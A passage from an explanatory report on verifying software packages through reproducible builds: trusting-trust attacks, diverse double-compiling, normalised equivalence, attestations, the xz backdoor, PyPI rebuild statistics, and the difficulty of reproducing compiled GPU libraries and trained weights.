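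The attack takes little code. Thompson's original program had 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. He sent it to Russ Cox of research!rsc, who ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long. From the same clean source, the malicious compiler produced a 12,918-byte compiler, which then built a login program that accepted the secret password. The Bell Labs group that received the original in the 1970s became suspicious because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and they might not have noticed the attack without that bug.

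A rebuild with the same compiler does not help, since every rebuilder who uses it gets the same malicious result. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a defence that uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. The defender takes four steps:

1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. Otherwise the compiler cannot reproduce itself, and the later comparison would mean nothing.
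2. Compile s with T. The result, B, should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because another compiler produced it.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
4. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

If s is the source of A, then A and B are compiled from the same source code and should give the same output for the same input. Compiling s with A produces A, and compiling it with B produces C, so C and A should be identical. If A contains code that is missing from s, C will not match A, because A was not used to make C.

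The second compiler, T, may be slow, and it may even contain malware, as long as that malware does not affect this compilation in the same way as any malware in A, the compiler being tested. Wheeler therefore recommends choosing a T with a separate history, ideally one older than A that runs on a different system. The first public demonstration tested the small compiler tcc, with the widely used gcc as T. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could add self-copying code to the source of one release and delete it from the next. Defenders should therefore repeat the procedure for every release, or at least read every change.

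Another approach is to avoid needing a compiler to compile itself. Each version of the Go compiler can be built with an earlier release, and anyone can repeat the whole chain of builds from Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C.

Packages written only in Python need no compiler, but they need a build tool. A compromised build tool could inject code into every wheel it makes (snarky.ca), and a rebuilder who installed the same version would get the same injected code.

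### Agreement among rebuilders

If one rebuilder's result differs from the published package, either could be at fault, but if several rebuilders get the same result and it differs from the publisher's, the published package is probably at fault. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* describes verified reproducible builds as those where independent parties reach a consensus on the correct result and any deviation deserves scrutiny.

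A match is also more convincing when several independent rebuilders report it. If each of three rebuilders independently has a one in a hundred chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. The attacker would also have to make all three report the same false result. A different hash from one honest rebuilder would be enough to reveal a problem.

Rebuilders' chances of failure are never quite independent, because they can all fail together if they use the same compiler, the same prepared system image or the same bad source. Three rebuilds with different tools are stronger evidence than ten with the same tools, although different tools also cause more harmless differences in the output.

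Running a rebuilder need not cost much. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports on a service at Hochschule Luzern, a university in Lucerne, that checks Arch's official packages. Its main machine is a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory. The service marks each package as good, bad or not yet checked, and publishes the logs. "Bad" covers both failed builds and builds that gave a different result, so the label alone is not evidence of an attack.

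PyPI could make successful rebuilds useful to people who will never rebuild anything themselves. A post on snarky.ca proposes that trusted organisations report successful rebuilds to PyPI, which would then show who had reproduced each file. Installers could then prefer files that had been reproduced. Under the proposal, reproducibility would remain a bonus for publishers and not a requirement.

### Normalised equivalence

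Most published wheels fail strict comparison, nearly always for harmless reasons, and engineers who see hundreds of false alarms stop reading them. The alternative is normalised equivalence, which means that two packages match after differences judged harmless are removed.

Dietrich and White define it with a function, norm, that turns a package into a standard description:

```
a is equivalent to b   ⇔   norm(a) = norm(b)
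```

In the timestamp example, a function that left out the zip archive's timestamps would give the same description for both wheels. Under this definition, identical packages are always equivalent, and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. But the definition's usefulness depends on the function, because one that deleted everything would make all packages equivalent.

The function should therefore remove only what cannot affect behaviour. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave the same, as Pohl and colleagues note, so a safe function will sometimes report a difference between packages that behave the same.

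Dietrich and White's tool, daleq4py, shows what the rules look like for wheels without compiled code:

- It ignores comments and formatting in Python files, but keeps the code.
- It ignores the name and version of the build tool, if the tool is on a list of known ones.
- It ignores differences of spelling in the list of dependencies, such as capital letters, but keeps the dependencies.
- It ignores the RECORD file, because it calculates the hash of every other file itself.

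The rule about build tools also lets a rebuilder use a different version of the tool, or another tool altogether, and still get an equivalent wheel. The result then doesn't depend on trusting the publisher's build tool. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler for much the same reason.

A normalising function must keep anything that can run or that decides what runs. In a Python wheel, this includes compiled libraries, startup files such as .pth files, and the list of commands the installer will create. The function must also keep the dependency list in METADATA, because one added name is enough to bring in a malicious package. It must keep data files too, because code can load a hidden program from them.

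The boundary is easy to get wrong. Solarin and colleagues sort matches into levels:

| Level | What may differ |
|---|---|
| 1: byte-identical | Nothing |
| 2: content-identical | Details of the archive, such as times, order and permissions |
| 3: code-identical | Also listed files and fields that the researchers judged non-executable |
| 4: behaviourally equivalent | Anything that analysis shows to have no effect; the study did not attempt this |

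The researchers' list for level 3 includes METADATA and generated files called _version.py. A _version.py file is Python code that can run on import, so an attacker could hide malicious code there if a check skipped the whole file. The researchers say that a level 3 match is evidence that a package corresponds to its source, but not proof that every ignored difference is harmless.

Even comments can matter, because a program can read its own source file. Code already in the repository could decode a payload from a comment that an attacker adds during the build. This is far-fetched for most packages, but an attacker who knows the comparison rules can design around them. daleq4py guards against one such trick, in which a package imitates the tool's internal entries to force a match.

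Dietrich and White consider concern about accepting a malicious wheel largely unjustified, because the normalisation rules are designed to preserve behaviour. However, they reviewed the rules by hand and have no machine-checked proof. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) gives some reason for caution. It tested several methods of comparing compiled programs and found a few cases in which methods expected to be safe were not. Wheeler had earlier called it "extremely difficult" to show that differences are harmless when an adversary is involved. A byte-for-byte match is still the stronger result, so normalised equivalence is best used to decide which mismatches people should look at first.

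### Signed records of a build

Rebuilding is a way to check a package without trusting the publisher's build system. A signed record asks users to trust that system and makes it state what it did. Most such records are provenance attestations, and several standards and services surround them:

| Mechanism | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance attestation | A build system produced the file with this hash from this repository and commit | Whether the build system was compromised, and whether the source is safe |
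| Sigstore signature | A particular account or workflow signed this file at this time | What the account or workflow did before signing |
| SLSA build levels | The record and the build system meet a given standard of protection | Whether the source is safe |
| PyPI attestation (PEP 740) | The project's publishing workflow vouches for this file, and may state its source | Whether that workflow built the file honestly |
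| npm provenance | A cloud build service made the package from this commit with this workflow | Whether the workflow or its inputs were malicious |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from a workflow that the project had named | Whether somebody had altered the workflow |

Sigstore is a free signing service that spares signers from guarding a private key for years. The signer proves an identity, for example as a particular GitHub workflow, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which helps only if somebody monitors it. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) argue for logging every published open-source file, because the rightful owner could then notice an entry for a release they never made.

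SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build. Build level 1 requires a provenance record, but the record may be unsigned and easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the project's build steps, so that a malicious step cannot simply write a false record.

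PEP 740 is the 2024 standard that lets PyPI accept attestations, check them on upload and pass them on to users. npm provenance is a similar system for JavaScript packages. Trusted publishing is a login method and produces no statement about the build. It replaces a long-lived upload key, which an attacker could steal and use months later, with a credential that expires within minutes. It depends on the registry checking identities correctly, and npm's version has had a flaw.

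A malicious file can have a valid signature. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, as Benedetti and colleagues recount, attackers subverted the build system so that it produced malicious programs signed with the company's official keys. The 2024 attack on ultralytics, a computer-vision package, also went through the build. According to Pohl and colleagues, attackers poisoned a cache that the GitHub workflow used, and the package on PyPI contained functions absent from its source. In such a case, an attestation could correctly identify the repository, commit and workflow, but a clean rebuild from that commit would differ from the published package.

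The record can also name the wrong commit without any attack. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python package for controlling the clock in tests, the attestation pointed to the commit that started the release workflow, but the release came from a later commit that changed the version number. When Dietrich and White ran the rebuild tool macaron, it followed the attestation and built version 1.5.1. Macaron's developers have since fixed this.

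Attestations and rebuilds work best together. An attestation gives the rebuilder a commit to start from, so they don't have to guess it from a tag. The rebuild then checks what the build system did with that commit. However, Solarin and colleagues found that current attestations often lack other information a rebuilder needs, such as the exact versions of the build tools and the changes a workflow makes to the source.

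### Malicious source and the xz backdoor

If an attacker gets malicious code into the source that everyone builds from, every honest rebuilder will reproduce it, and the matching hashes will show only that the packages are identical. Reproducible builds make it harder to hide malicious code anywhere but the source, where people can read it. How much that helps depends on whether anyone reads the source and on which files count as part of it.

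Reproducible Builds says that source code is usually either a particular revision from version control or a source archive, but its definition doesn't require one or the other. The choice mattered in the attack on xz because the release archives contained a malicious build script that was not in the version-control repository.

xz is a compression tool that most Linux systems include. An unknown person or group using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer. On 23 February 2024, as Lins and colleagues describe, Jia Tan added two compressed test files to the repository. They looked like ordinary samples for testing the program, one of them deliberately corrupt, but they contained the parts of a backdoor. Nothing in the repository unpacked them.

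The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Besides the archives that GitHub generates from the repository, the release included source archives that Jia Tan had uploaded by hand. These contained a build file, build-to-host.m4, which Jia Tan had kept out of the repository. When someone built a Debian or RPM package from such an archive, build-to-host.m4 decoded the first test file into a script. The script decoded the second into compiled code and linked it into xz's library. On affected servers, whoever held a particular private key could then run commands through the remote login service without logging in.

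Debian's reproducible-builds project did not detect the attack because, as Benedetti and colleagues explain, it used the released archive as its source. The archive contained the extra file, so an honest rebuild unpacked the same backdoor, produced the same library and met the definition of a reproducible build.

A rebuild from the repository would have lacked the extra file, so the test files would have stayed inert and the resulting library would have differed from the one Debian distributed. The comparison would have had to run in a Debian or RPM build environment, because the malicious file acted only during those builds. On another system, both versions might have been clean and matched.

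*How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) turns this idea into a routine check for the Linux distribution NixOS. xz poses a special difficulty because distributions need it very early, to unpack other software's source code. The paper proposes letting the system build its basic tools first, then rebuilding suspect packages from independently obtained source archives and checking whether the results match bit for bit. Comparing the built programs has an advantage over comparing the archives, because legitimate release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks.

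Freund (2024) found the backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he reported noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and tracing the cause to xz. A rebuild from the repository might have led to the discovery of the backdoor sooner, but only because Jia Tan had hidden the trigger outside the repository. If the trigger had been in the repository too, the rebuild would have matched the released package.

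Python packages can also be rebuilt from either a release archive or the repository. The release archive is called a source distribution, and the publisher's tools may rewrite or generate files when they create it. Someone who rebuilds a wheel from the source distribution on PyPI can detect changes introduced between the source distribution and the published wheel. If an attacker altered the source distribution itself, this check would miss the change, and only a rebuild from the repository could expose it.

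## Measurements of how many published packages can be reproduced

A difference between a rebuilt package and the published one is a useful warning only if uncompromised packages normally match. On PyPI, most do not match byte for byte. In July 2026, Dietrich and White reported how often popular Python packages fail to match and how much normalised equivalence helps.

### Rebuilding popular PyPI releases

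The researchers took 2,500 highly ranked packages and up to five recent releases of each, which gave 12,180 releases after they merged duplicate names. They excluded 1,731 releases that contain compiled code, because neither of their rebuild tools handles them. That left 10,449 pure-Python releases.

The experiment used two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. Both look for a release's repository and commit, determine how to build the release, and run the build in an isolated environment. The experiment took about 24 days on one Apple computer.

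macaron produced a wheel for 7,106 of the pure-Python releases (68.0%) and oss-rebuild for 5,908 (56.5%). Both succeeded on 5,066, so at least one of them succeeded on 7,948 (76.1%). They tended to fail at different stages:

| Where the rebuild stopped | macaron (3,343 failures) | oss-rebuild (4,541 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a PyPI wheel to compare with | Does not apply | 29.0% |
| Finding the repository and commit | 41.9% | 24.6% |
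| Working out the build instructions | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Preparing the build environment | 27.7% | 11.9% |
| Running the project's build | 19.9% | 3.4% |
| Producing the expected wheel | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| Unclear | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Some of these failures look easy to fix. In 295 cases, oss-rebuild stopped because the capitals or dashes in the name of a folder inside the wheel differed from those in the expected name. Other failures come from the variety of Python build tools. oss-rebuild did not support the build tool used for version 1.83.13 of LiteLLM, the package that attackers compromised twice in 2026. macaron failed on LiteLLM 1.84.0rc1 because it could not get the exact build tool version that the project required.

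A successful build is of little use if it started from the wrong source. The two tools selected the same repository and commit for 96.3% of the 5,066 releases that both rebuilt. Some of the differences were harmless, such as when a project had moved to a new GitHub address. But both tools rely on similar information, including version tags, so they can both select the same wrong commit.

Dietrich and White therefore compared the Python files in each published wheel with the source the tool had chosen, ignoring comments and formatting. They called a release source-equivalent if every Python file in the wheel had a match. This was true of 83.9% of macaron's rebuilds and 93.8% of oss-rebuild's. The rest may still have come from the right commit, because a build can legitimately generate or rewrite Python files.

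The comparison of wheels begins only after this. The study's percentages have different denominators, so the last column below gives each count as a share of all 12,180 releases.

| Result | Tool | Releases | Rate in the study | Share of all 12,180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild produced a wheel | macaron | 7,106 | 68.0% of pure-Python releases | 58.3% |
| | oss-rebuild | 5,908 | 56.5% of pure-Python releases | 48.5% |
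| Source-equivalent | macaron | 5,960 | 83.9% of rebuilds | 48.9% |
| | oss-rebuild | 5,541 | 93.8% of rebuilds | 45.5% |
| Byte-identical to the PyPI wheel | macaron | 1,092 | 15.4% of rebuilds | 9.0% |
| | oss-rebuild | 1,131 | 19.1% of rebuilds | 9.3% |
| Equivalent after normalisation | macaron | 3,588 | 60.2% of source-equivalent rebuilds | 29.5% |
| | oss-rebuild | 4,374 | 78.9% of source-equivalent rebuilds | 35.9% |

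A byte-for-byte check with either tool would confirm about one popular release in eleven. Using the researchers' normalisation tool, daleq4py, raises the share to roughly a third. The last column counts releases with compiled code as unconfirmed, as they would be for a user checking a particular package. Dietrich and White regard their equivalence rates as a lower bound, because further rules could remove more harmless differences.

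### How likely a mismatch is to mean tampering

Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers have tampered with one release in 10,000, and that a tampered release always differs from its rebuild. Let p be the share of releases that are tampered with, and f the share of honest releases that differ anyway. Then:

```
chance that a mismatch means tampering = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)
```

Of oss-rebuild's 5,908 rebuilds, 4,777 differed from the published wheel, so f, the share of uncompromised releases that trigger an alarm, is about 0.81. If one release in 10,000 were compromised, it would trigger an alarm, and so would about 8,085 of the other 9,999. An alarm would therefore have a 1 in 8,086 chance of being real, or about 0.01%.

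Normalisation reduces f. In the table below, a release passes the normalised check only if it was source-equivalent and daleq4py also classed the two wheels as equivalent. The calculation for macaron excludes 470 rebuilds that had no published wheel to compare with.

| Tool | Comparison | Rebuilds that fail it | False alarms per 9,999 honest releases | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
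| oss-rebuild | Byte for byte | 4,777 of 5,908 | 8,085 | 1 in 8,086 |
| oss-rebuild | Normalised | 1,534 of 5,908 | 2,596 | 1 in 2,597 |
| macaron | Byte for byte | 5,544 of 6,636 | 8,354 | 1 in 8,355 |
| macaron | Normalised | 3,048 of 6,636 | 4,593 | 1 in 4,594 |

The odds would look better, at 1 in 2,107 for oss-rebuild and 1 in 3,980 for macaron, if the calculation used only source-equivalent releases. But that would leave out many of the releases that a security team most needs to examine, because a wheel fails the source comparison when an attacker adds a Python file to it.

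Normalisation thus removes about two-thirds of oss-rebuild's false alarms and almost half of macaron's, but nearly every remaining alarm is still false. When Solarin and colleagues traced the causes of 48 mismatches by hand, each took 30 to 60 minutes. At half an hour each, checking oss-rebuild's byte-for-byte alarms to find one bad release would take about 4,000 hours. Checking the alarms left after normalisation would take about 1,300.

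In practice nobody would finish this work. Engineers would start to ignore the alarms, including the one real one, a problem that Dietrich and White call alert fatigue. Automation may reduce the work. Solarin and colleagues had an AI coding agent diagnose another 134 packages, testing each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding, while a second agent reviewed the results.

The odds that a mismatch indicates a bad release also depend heavily on which releases people check. If a team rebuilds only releases that already look suspicious for some other reason, and one in 100 of those is bad, a mismatch after oss-rebuild and normalisation has about a 1 in 27 chance of coming from a bad release, which leaves a manageable number of alarms. Rebuilding may therefore work better as a second test than as a general alarm, at least until more uncompromised packages match their rebuilds.

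### Why the rates differ between ecosystems

Other studies report reproducibility rates from 0% to 100%, partly because they test different things. Benedetti and colleagues asked whether building the same source twice gives the same package. They randomly sampled 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems and built the latest source of each package repeatedly on one machine, changing conditions such as the clock, time zone and default file permissions. They did not compare their builds with the published packages.

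| Ecosystem | Reproducible with the usual tools | After changes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 100% | – | Nothing needed |
| Cargo (Rust) | 100% | – | Nothing needed |
| PyPI (Python) | 12.2% | 98% | Patches to the packaging tools |
| Maven (Java) | 2.1% | 92.6% | A setting that fixes the build time |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 0% | 97.1%, then 99.9% | A fixed build time, then patches |
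| Go | Does not apply | – | Packages point to a repository, with no built archive |

The differences in the second column come mostly from the tools' defaults. npm and Cargo write fixed values into every archive, while the usual Python, Java and Ruby tools recorded the current time or the files' own times. Benedetti and colleagues conclude that a few changes to shared tools could make nearly all packages reproducible without work by individual developers. The percentages cover only packages that build, because the researchers replaced about 800 packages in each ecosystem whose repository was missing or whose build failed.

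The perfect score for npm also reflects only the packing step. Many JavaScript projects first translate, combine or compress their code with a build script, and Pohl and colleagues point out that npm's packing command does not run that script. They contrast their result with a 2020 study by Goswami and colleagues, which ran the build scripts and compared the output with the published files. Almost 40% of the 3,390 versions it tested could not be reproduced.

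Debian shows the same gap. More than 95% of its packages give the same result when built twice under varied conditions, but Benedetti and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that reproduced only about 30% of the packages Debian was distributing. Compilers and libraries change over time, so a later rebuild has to recover the original versions.

Solarin and colleagues ran both tests on 34,005 packages from four registries. When they built each package twice, the two results were byte-identical for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the registry. Far fewer matched the published package, even though the researchers also accepted matches that were only content-identical or code-identical. These are the results for packages without provenance attestations:

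| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Share of the sample that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The rates across whole registries must be lower, because the sample excluded packages with no link to a public repository. Such packages made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of each registry.

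crates.io does best because its packages carry a file that names the source commit, and because nearly all publishers use the same packaging process. PyPI publishers choose among many build tools, with very different results. Wheels from hatchling often match with little normalisation, while those from the older setup.py method rarely match at all. A package's size, age and popularity make little difference.

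Timestamps caused most of the failures in Benedetti and colleagues' tests, but accounted for only 18 of the 185 causes identified by Solarin and colleagues, who had already fixed the build date in their rebuilds. Most of the other causes involved missing information: 47 cases of a different build tool or dependency version, 38 of source code that the publisher's automated workflow had changed, and 28 of files that the workflow had generated. In a trial on 210 packages, running the publisher's workflow again improved the result for only five.

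PyPI packages with attestations matched far more often than those without, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers ignored the attestations and searched for the commit themselves. Using the commit recorded in the attestation raised the share of packages that matched by only 3.6 percentage points for PyPI and 1.5 for npm. Projects that publish attestations seem to have more orderly builds, so requiring attestations from everyone would probably not raise other projects to the same match rate.

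#### What Nix records

The package manager Nix records most of the information that PyPI lacks. Each package has a recipe that specifies the exact source by its hash and lists every dependency. Nix's servers build the package with access only to what the recipe lists, and store the result in a public cache.

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023, totalling 709,816 package builds. They compared the results with the cached copies that users had received. More than 99% of the packages still built. Apart from one bad snapshot in June 2020, between 69% and 91% were byte-identical to the cached copies, and the share tended to rise over time.

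The share of Python packages in the collection that were reproducible rose from 27.64% in December 2017 to 98.28% in April 2023, so Python itself does not explain PyPI's low rate. Malka and colleagues did not establish which of Nix's features produced this result, and they note that it may be partly due to years of work by others on the underlying tools. Haskell packages stayed at around 60% under the same system, so good records are not enough when a language's compiler produces varying output.

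The researchers took each package's dependencies from the cache instead of rebuilding them, so a compromised tool there could have affected both builds alike.

The study also suggests that a team could reduce false alarms by investigating a mismatch only when the package used to match. Excluding the June 2020 snapshot, an average of 0.60% of packages went from reproducible to non-reproducible between one snapshot and the next, about four months later. If PyPI packages were as steady, the team would face about 60 false alarms per 10,000 releases, instead of thousands. But in June 2020 an update to pip changed how it compiled Python files, and the share of reproducible Python packages in Nix fell to 6.01%, so this kind of alarm would have gone off for nearly every Python package at once.

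None of these studies measured how many real attacks rebuilding would catch. They tested ordinary packages and looked for harmless causes of differences, and Dietrich and White say they do not treat mismatches over the choice of source as evidence of malicious activity. A direct test would rebuild known malicious releases from their stated source and count how many differed from the result. Without such a test, the assumption that a tampered release always differs remains a best case, and it fails whenever the malicious code is already in the source. Rebuilding also gives no useful warning about a release that the tools cannot rebuild.

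### What developers said in 2022

Before rebuilding services existed for PyPI and npm, volunteers in Linux distributions and similar projects did most of the work. For *It's like flossing your teeth*, Fourné, Wermke and colleagues interviewed 24 people connected with the Reproducible Builds project in late 2022 about what helped and what got in the way.

The most common motive was better software, which 18 of them mentioned. Businesses cared mainly about speed. If a build always gives the same result, a company can store and reuse that result instead of rebuilding everything. One developer pursued reproducible builds because undeclared dependencies sometimes stopped about 500 colleagues from building anything for half a day.

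Thirteen interviewees also gave reasons for not doing the work, or for doing less of it. They said it was repetitive and that some employers saw no point in it. Fixes often had to go into other projects' code. Those projects rarely refused outright, but one participant said, "The most common interaction with upstream is silence." Others complained that a package could pass every test and then lose its reproducible status when somebody thought to vary another part of the build environment.

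Fourné and colleagues recruited mainly from the project's mailing list, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. Developers who had never tried reproducible builds might have named other obstacles. Several participants thought full reproducibility was impractical, but Nix has since come close to it across a very large collection of packages, so some of their pessimism now looks dated.

The progress was also often accidental. Malka and colleagues examined 100 changes that had made a Nix package reproducible, and 93 did not mention reproducibility. Most were routine version updates. Large fixes were more often deliberate. Of the 15 that repaired the most packages, eight came from people who said they were fixing a reproducibility problem.

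Projects that reach full reproducibility can still have trouble maintaining it. Reproducible Builds' *Project Updates* (2025) collects summaries from the project's annual meeting. In it, the team behind Apache Airflow, a Python tool for scheduling data processing, reports that its builds are 100% reproducible, but lists "Breaking often" first among the subjects it offers to talk about.

### OSS Rebuild as a public service

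Google's OSS Rebuild service uses the oss-rebuild tool to rebuild other people's packages, which avoids having to persuade publishers. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) explains that the service derives build instructions automatically, repeats the build, and compares the result with the registry's copy after removing differences such as those in archive compression. When the two match, Google publishes a signed provenance attestation that meets SLSA build level 3 and includes the instructions, so that anyone can run the build again. Where automation fails, people can write the instructions by hand.

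This attestation comes from someone other than the package's publisher. It also works for old releases whose publishers never signed anything.

The service covers a small part of each registry. Shortly after the launch, Willison (2025), in *23rd July 2025*, counted 5,028 PyPI packages, 2,437 from crates.io and 2,048 from npm with at least one rebuilt version. PyPI holds hundreds of thousands of packages, but the rebuilt ones are among the most popular, so they account for a much larger share of downloads than of packages. The rebuilt packages included accelerate, a Hugging Face library for running model training on different kinds of hardware. At the time, people could read the attestations only through a command-line program, so an ordinary pip user would not have seen them.

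Google's *OSS Rebuild* project page still says that the service rebuilds only the most popular packages and is not an officially supported Google product. The page lists support for npm, PyPI and crates.io. In a 2026 talk, Suozzo also listed RubyGems and Debian, but Solarin and colleagues left RubyGems out of their comparison because they found no support for it.

Estimates of OSS Rebuild's success rate vary. Its team put the rate at about 50% for PyPI, under 50% for npm and over 50% for crates.io at the 2025 meeting, but did not say what the percentages were out of. Solarin and colleagues ran OSS Rebuild on 600 widely used packages, half of which it already tracked. It verified 158 of them (26%), while their own program verified 331 (55%). Even among the PyPI packages it tracked, OSS Rebuild verified only 26% of the versions they tested. It did better than their program on the npm packages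 it tracked (46% against 39%) because its hand-written instructions include build steps that a standard packing command leaves out.

Language models may help extend coverage to more packages. Many projects describe their build steps only in prose, and Suozzo reports that in early experiments models could work out even very complex builds with little human help.

Google also monitors each build, and Suozzo argues that unusual behaviour could reveal a backdoor like the one in xz, even if the malicious code is in the source. The launch announcement has no figures on how often this works. The more immediate problem for users is that a missing attestation is ambiguous. OSS Rebuild withholds one if the published package contains code that is absent from the public source, but also if the build failed or nobody has tried it yet. So many legitimate packages are still in the last two groups that refusing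 to install anything without an attestation would rule out most of PyPI.

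## Compiled libraries, GPU code and trained weights

When Dietrich and White tried to rebuild packages from PyPI, they skipped every release with compiled code. This excludes many of the packages that AI systems rely on most, such as PyTorch and vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once. Trained weights are even harder to check, because few outsiders could afford to repeat the training run that produced them.

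### From source files to a compiled wheel

Python is slow at arithmetic, so AI packages do most of it in C++, Rust or CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). A compiler turns each source file into machine code for one type of processor. NVIDIA's compiler separates out the GPU functions in CUDA code and can compile them once for each GPU generation the package supports. A linker joins the pieces into a shared library, which Python loads when a program imports the package. On Linux, another tool usually copies in system libraries that users' machines may lack, and the build tool packs everything into a wheel.

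A rebuilder who wants the same bytes has to fix many more inputs than for a pure-Python package:

| Input | How it changes the file | What a rebuilder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Another version may choose or arrange instructions differently | Use the exact versions, for example from a saved system image |
| GPU toolkit | CUDA, or AMD's equivalent ROCm, compiles the GPU code and adds code of its own | Use the exact release |
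| Target GPUs | Each GPU generation adds another block of machine code | List the generations explicitly |
| Processor options | The compiler may use any instruction that the build machine supports | Name a fixed instruction set |
| Bundled system libraries | The copies depend on what the build machine had installed | Record their versions and hashes |
| Closed-source vendor binaries | The vendor changes them between releases | Check their hashes |

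The generic version of PyTorch supports almost a dozen CUDA architectures, according to Flox, a company that packages software with Nix. SBOM generators often miss bundled libraries. Closed-source binaries, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN library of neural-network routines, limit what a rebuild can verify. A matching hash shows that the rebuilder and the publisher used the same copy, but nobody outside NVIDIA can check which source it came from.

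Compiled packages also vary between builds for some of the same reasons as pure-Python ones, such as stored folder names and steps that run in parallel. A determined team can remove such differences. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the developers of the Go language eliminated ten sources of variation, and since version 1.21 the Go compiler and its related tools have been identical whichever system builds them. PyTorch's developers have less control because their build uses many tools and libraries that other people maintain.

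### Building from source and checking the published file

A company can build its own wheels instead of using published ones. This protects the company if an attacker has taken over the publisher's build system or upload key, but it doesn't show whether the published wheel is clean unless the company also compares the two files.

Red Hat builds the Python packages for its AI products with Fromager, an open-source tool that rebuilds a whole dependency tree from source, including the build tools. Fromager works out the tree, builds it from the bottom up and saves the build order in a file, which a later run can follow to build the same collection again. The tool can also build separate versions for CUDA, ROCm and CPUs. Building related packages together helps because torch, torchvision and torchaudio share compiled code, and versions built against different CUDA toolkits may crash or silently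 give wrong numbers.

Fromager can block network access during compilation, so a malicious build script cannot download more code or send out secrets. Red Hat suggests that this could have prevented the 2024 ultralytics attack. Network isolation during the build would not have protected people who installed the malicious wheel from PyPI, and it does not stop code that runs only when a program imports the package. Someone who built ultralytics from its clean repository would have avoided the malicious code with or without network isolation.

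Red Hat also claims that the chain contains "no uninspectable, prebuilt binary". This may be true of the Python packages, but the sample CUDA settings point to an existing installation of NVIDIA's toolkit, much of which is closed source. Red Hat reports no comparison between Fromager's wheels and those on PyPI, so Fromager lets users avoid the publisher's build but doesn't verify it.

conda-forge, a community collection of packages with its own build recipes, does have published comparisons. Each package includes its recipe, and prefix.dev's *Conda-Forge Reproducibility* tracks attempts to rebuild packages from those recipes with the same version of the build tool. Packages without compiled code usually match the published file. Results for compiled packages from around May 2026 vary:

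| Package | Use | Platform | Rebuild identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepspeed 0.19.0 | Training large models | Linux | No |
| numba-cuda 0.30.2 | Running Python functions on NVIDIA GPUs | Linux | No |
| llama.cpp 9102 | Running language models on ordinary computers | Windows | No |
| adaptivecpp 25.10.0 | Compiling C++ for GPUs and other processors | Windows | Yes |
| mujoco 3.7.0 | Simulating physics, often for robotics | macOS | Yes |
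| uv 0.11.14 | Installing Python packages | Linux | Yes |

A rebuild of the same package can match the original on one platform but not on another. This happened on Linux and Windows with xtcocotools 1.14.3, a tool for scoring image recognition. Failed rebuilds can also take hours. A Windows rebuild of the statistics package nutpie ran for six hours, then stopped because it couldn't find any licence files to copy.

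These comparisons check conda-forge's build servers, and a match gives no information about a wheel that the same project uploaded to PyPI.

Finding the cause of a mismatch in a large compiled library can take weeks. Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, lets users compare packages from its different build servers. Courtès (2021), in *nnpack is not reproducible*, reported that two servers had produced different copies of PyTorch 1.9.0's main CPU library. The usual comparison tool took far too long on the 165 MiB file, so Courtès compared only the readable text in each copy. Some internal labels from NNPACK, a library bundled with PyTorch, appeared in a different order.

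Guix then packaged NNPACK separately. PyTorch now built reproducibly, but NNPACK still did not. Courtès suspected parallel building and later an unsorted dictionary. Another contributor, Kyle Meyer, traced the problem to a program that generates part of NNPACK's code. The program stored names in Python sets, which do not keep their items in a fixed order. The resulting difference between builds was harmless. Meyer's fix changed only a few lines, but it came five weeks after the first report.

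Debian's PyTorch 2.6.0 also passed a reproducibility test on 15 March 2025, according to Reproducible Builds' *pytorch*, but the test compared two fresh builds with each other, not with the package that Debian distributes. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to reproduce the distributed packages (Reproducible Builds, 2025).

The Guix and Debian results both concern CPU versions of PyTorch. People also build GPU versions from source. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), a developer mentions finishing one for CUDA 12, and Flox offers builds for specific GPUs. But nobody appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the CUDA wheels that the PyTorch and vLLM projects distribute, so users of those wheels have to trust the projects' build systems.

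### Why a second training run gives different weights

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in a shuffled order. A developer can repeat both by fixing the seed, the number from which a random number generator starts, in every library that uses one. Even then, two runs on the same GPU can end with different weights, because the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order and so round the results differently.

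Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the rest away. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Take three numbers in the common 32-bit format:

```
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  0 + 1                      =  1
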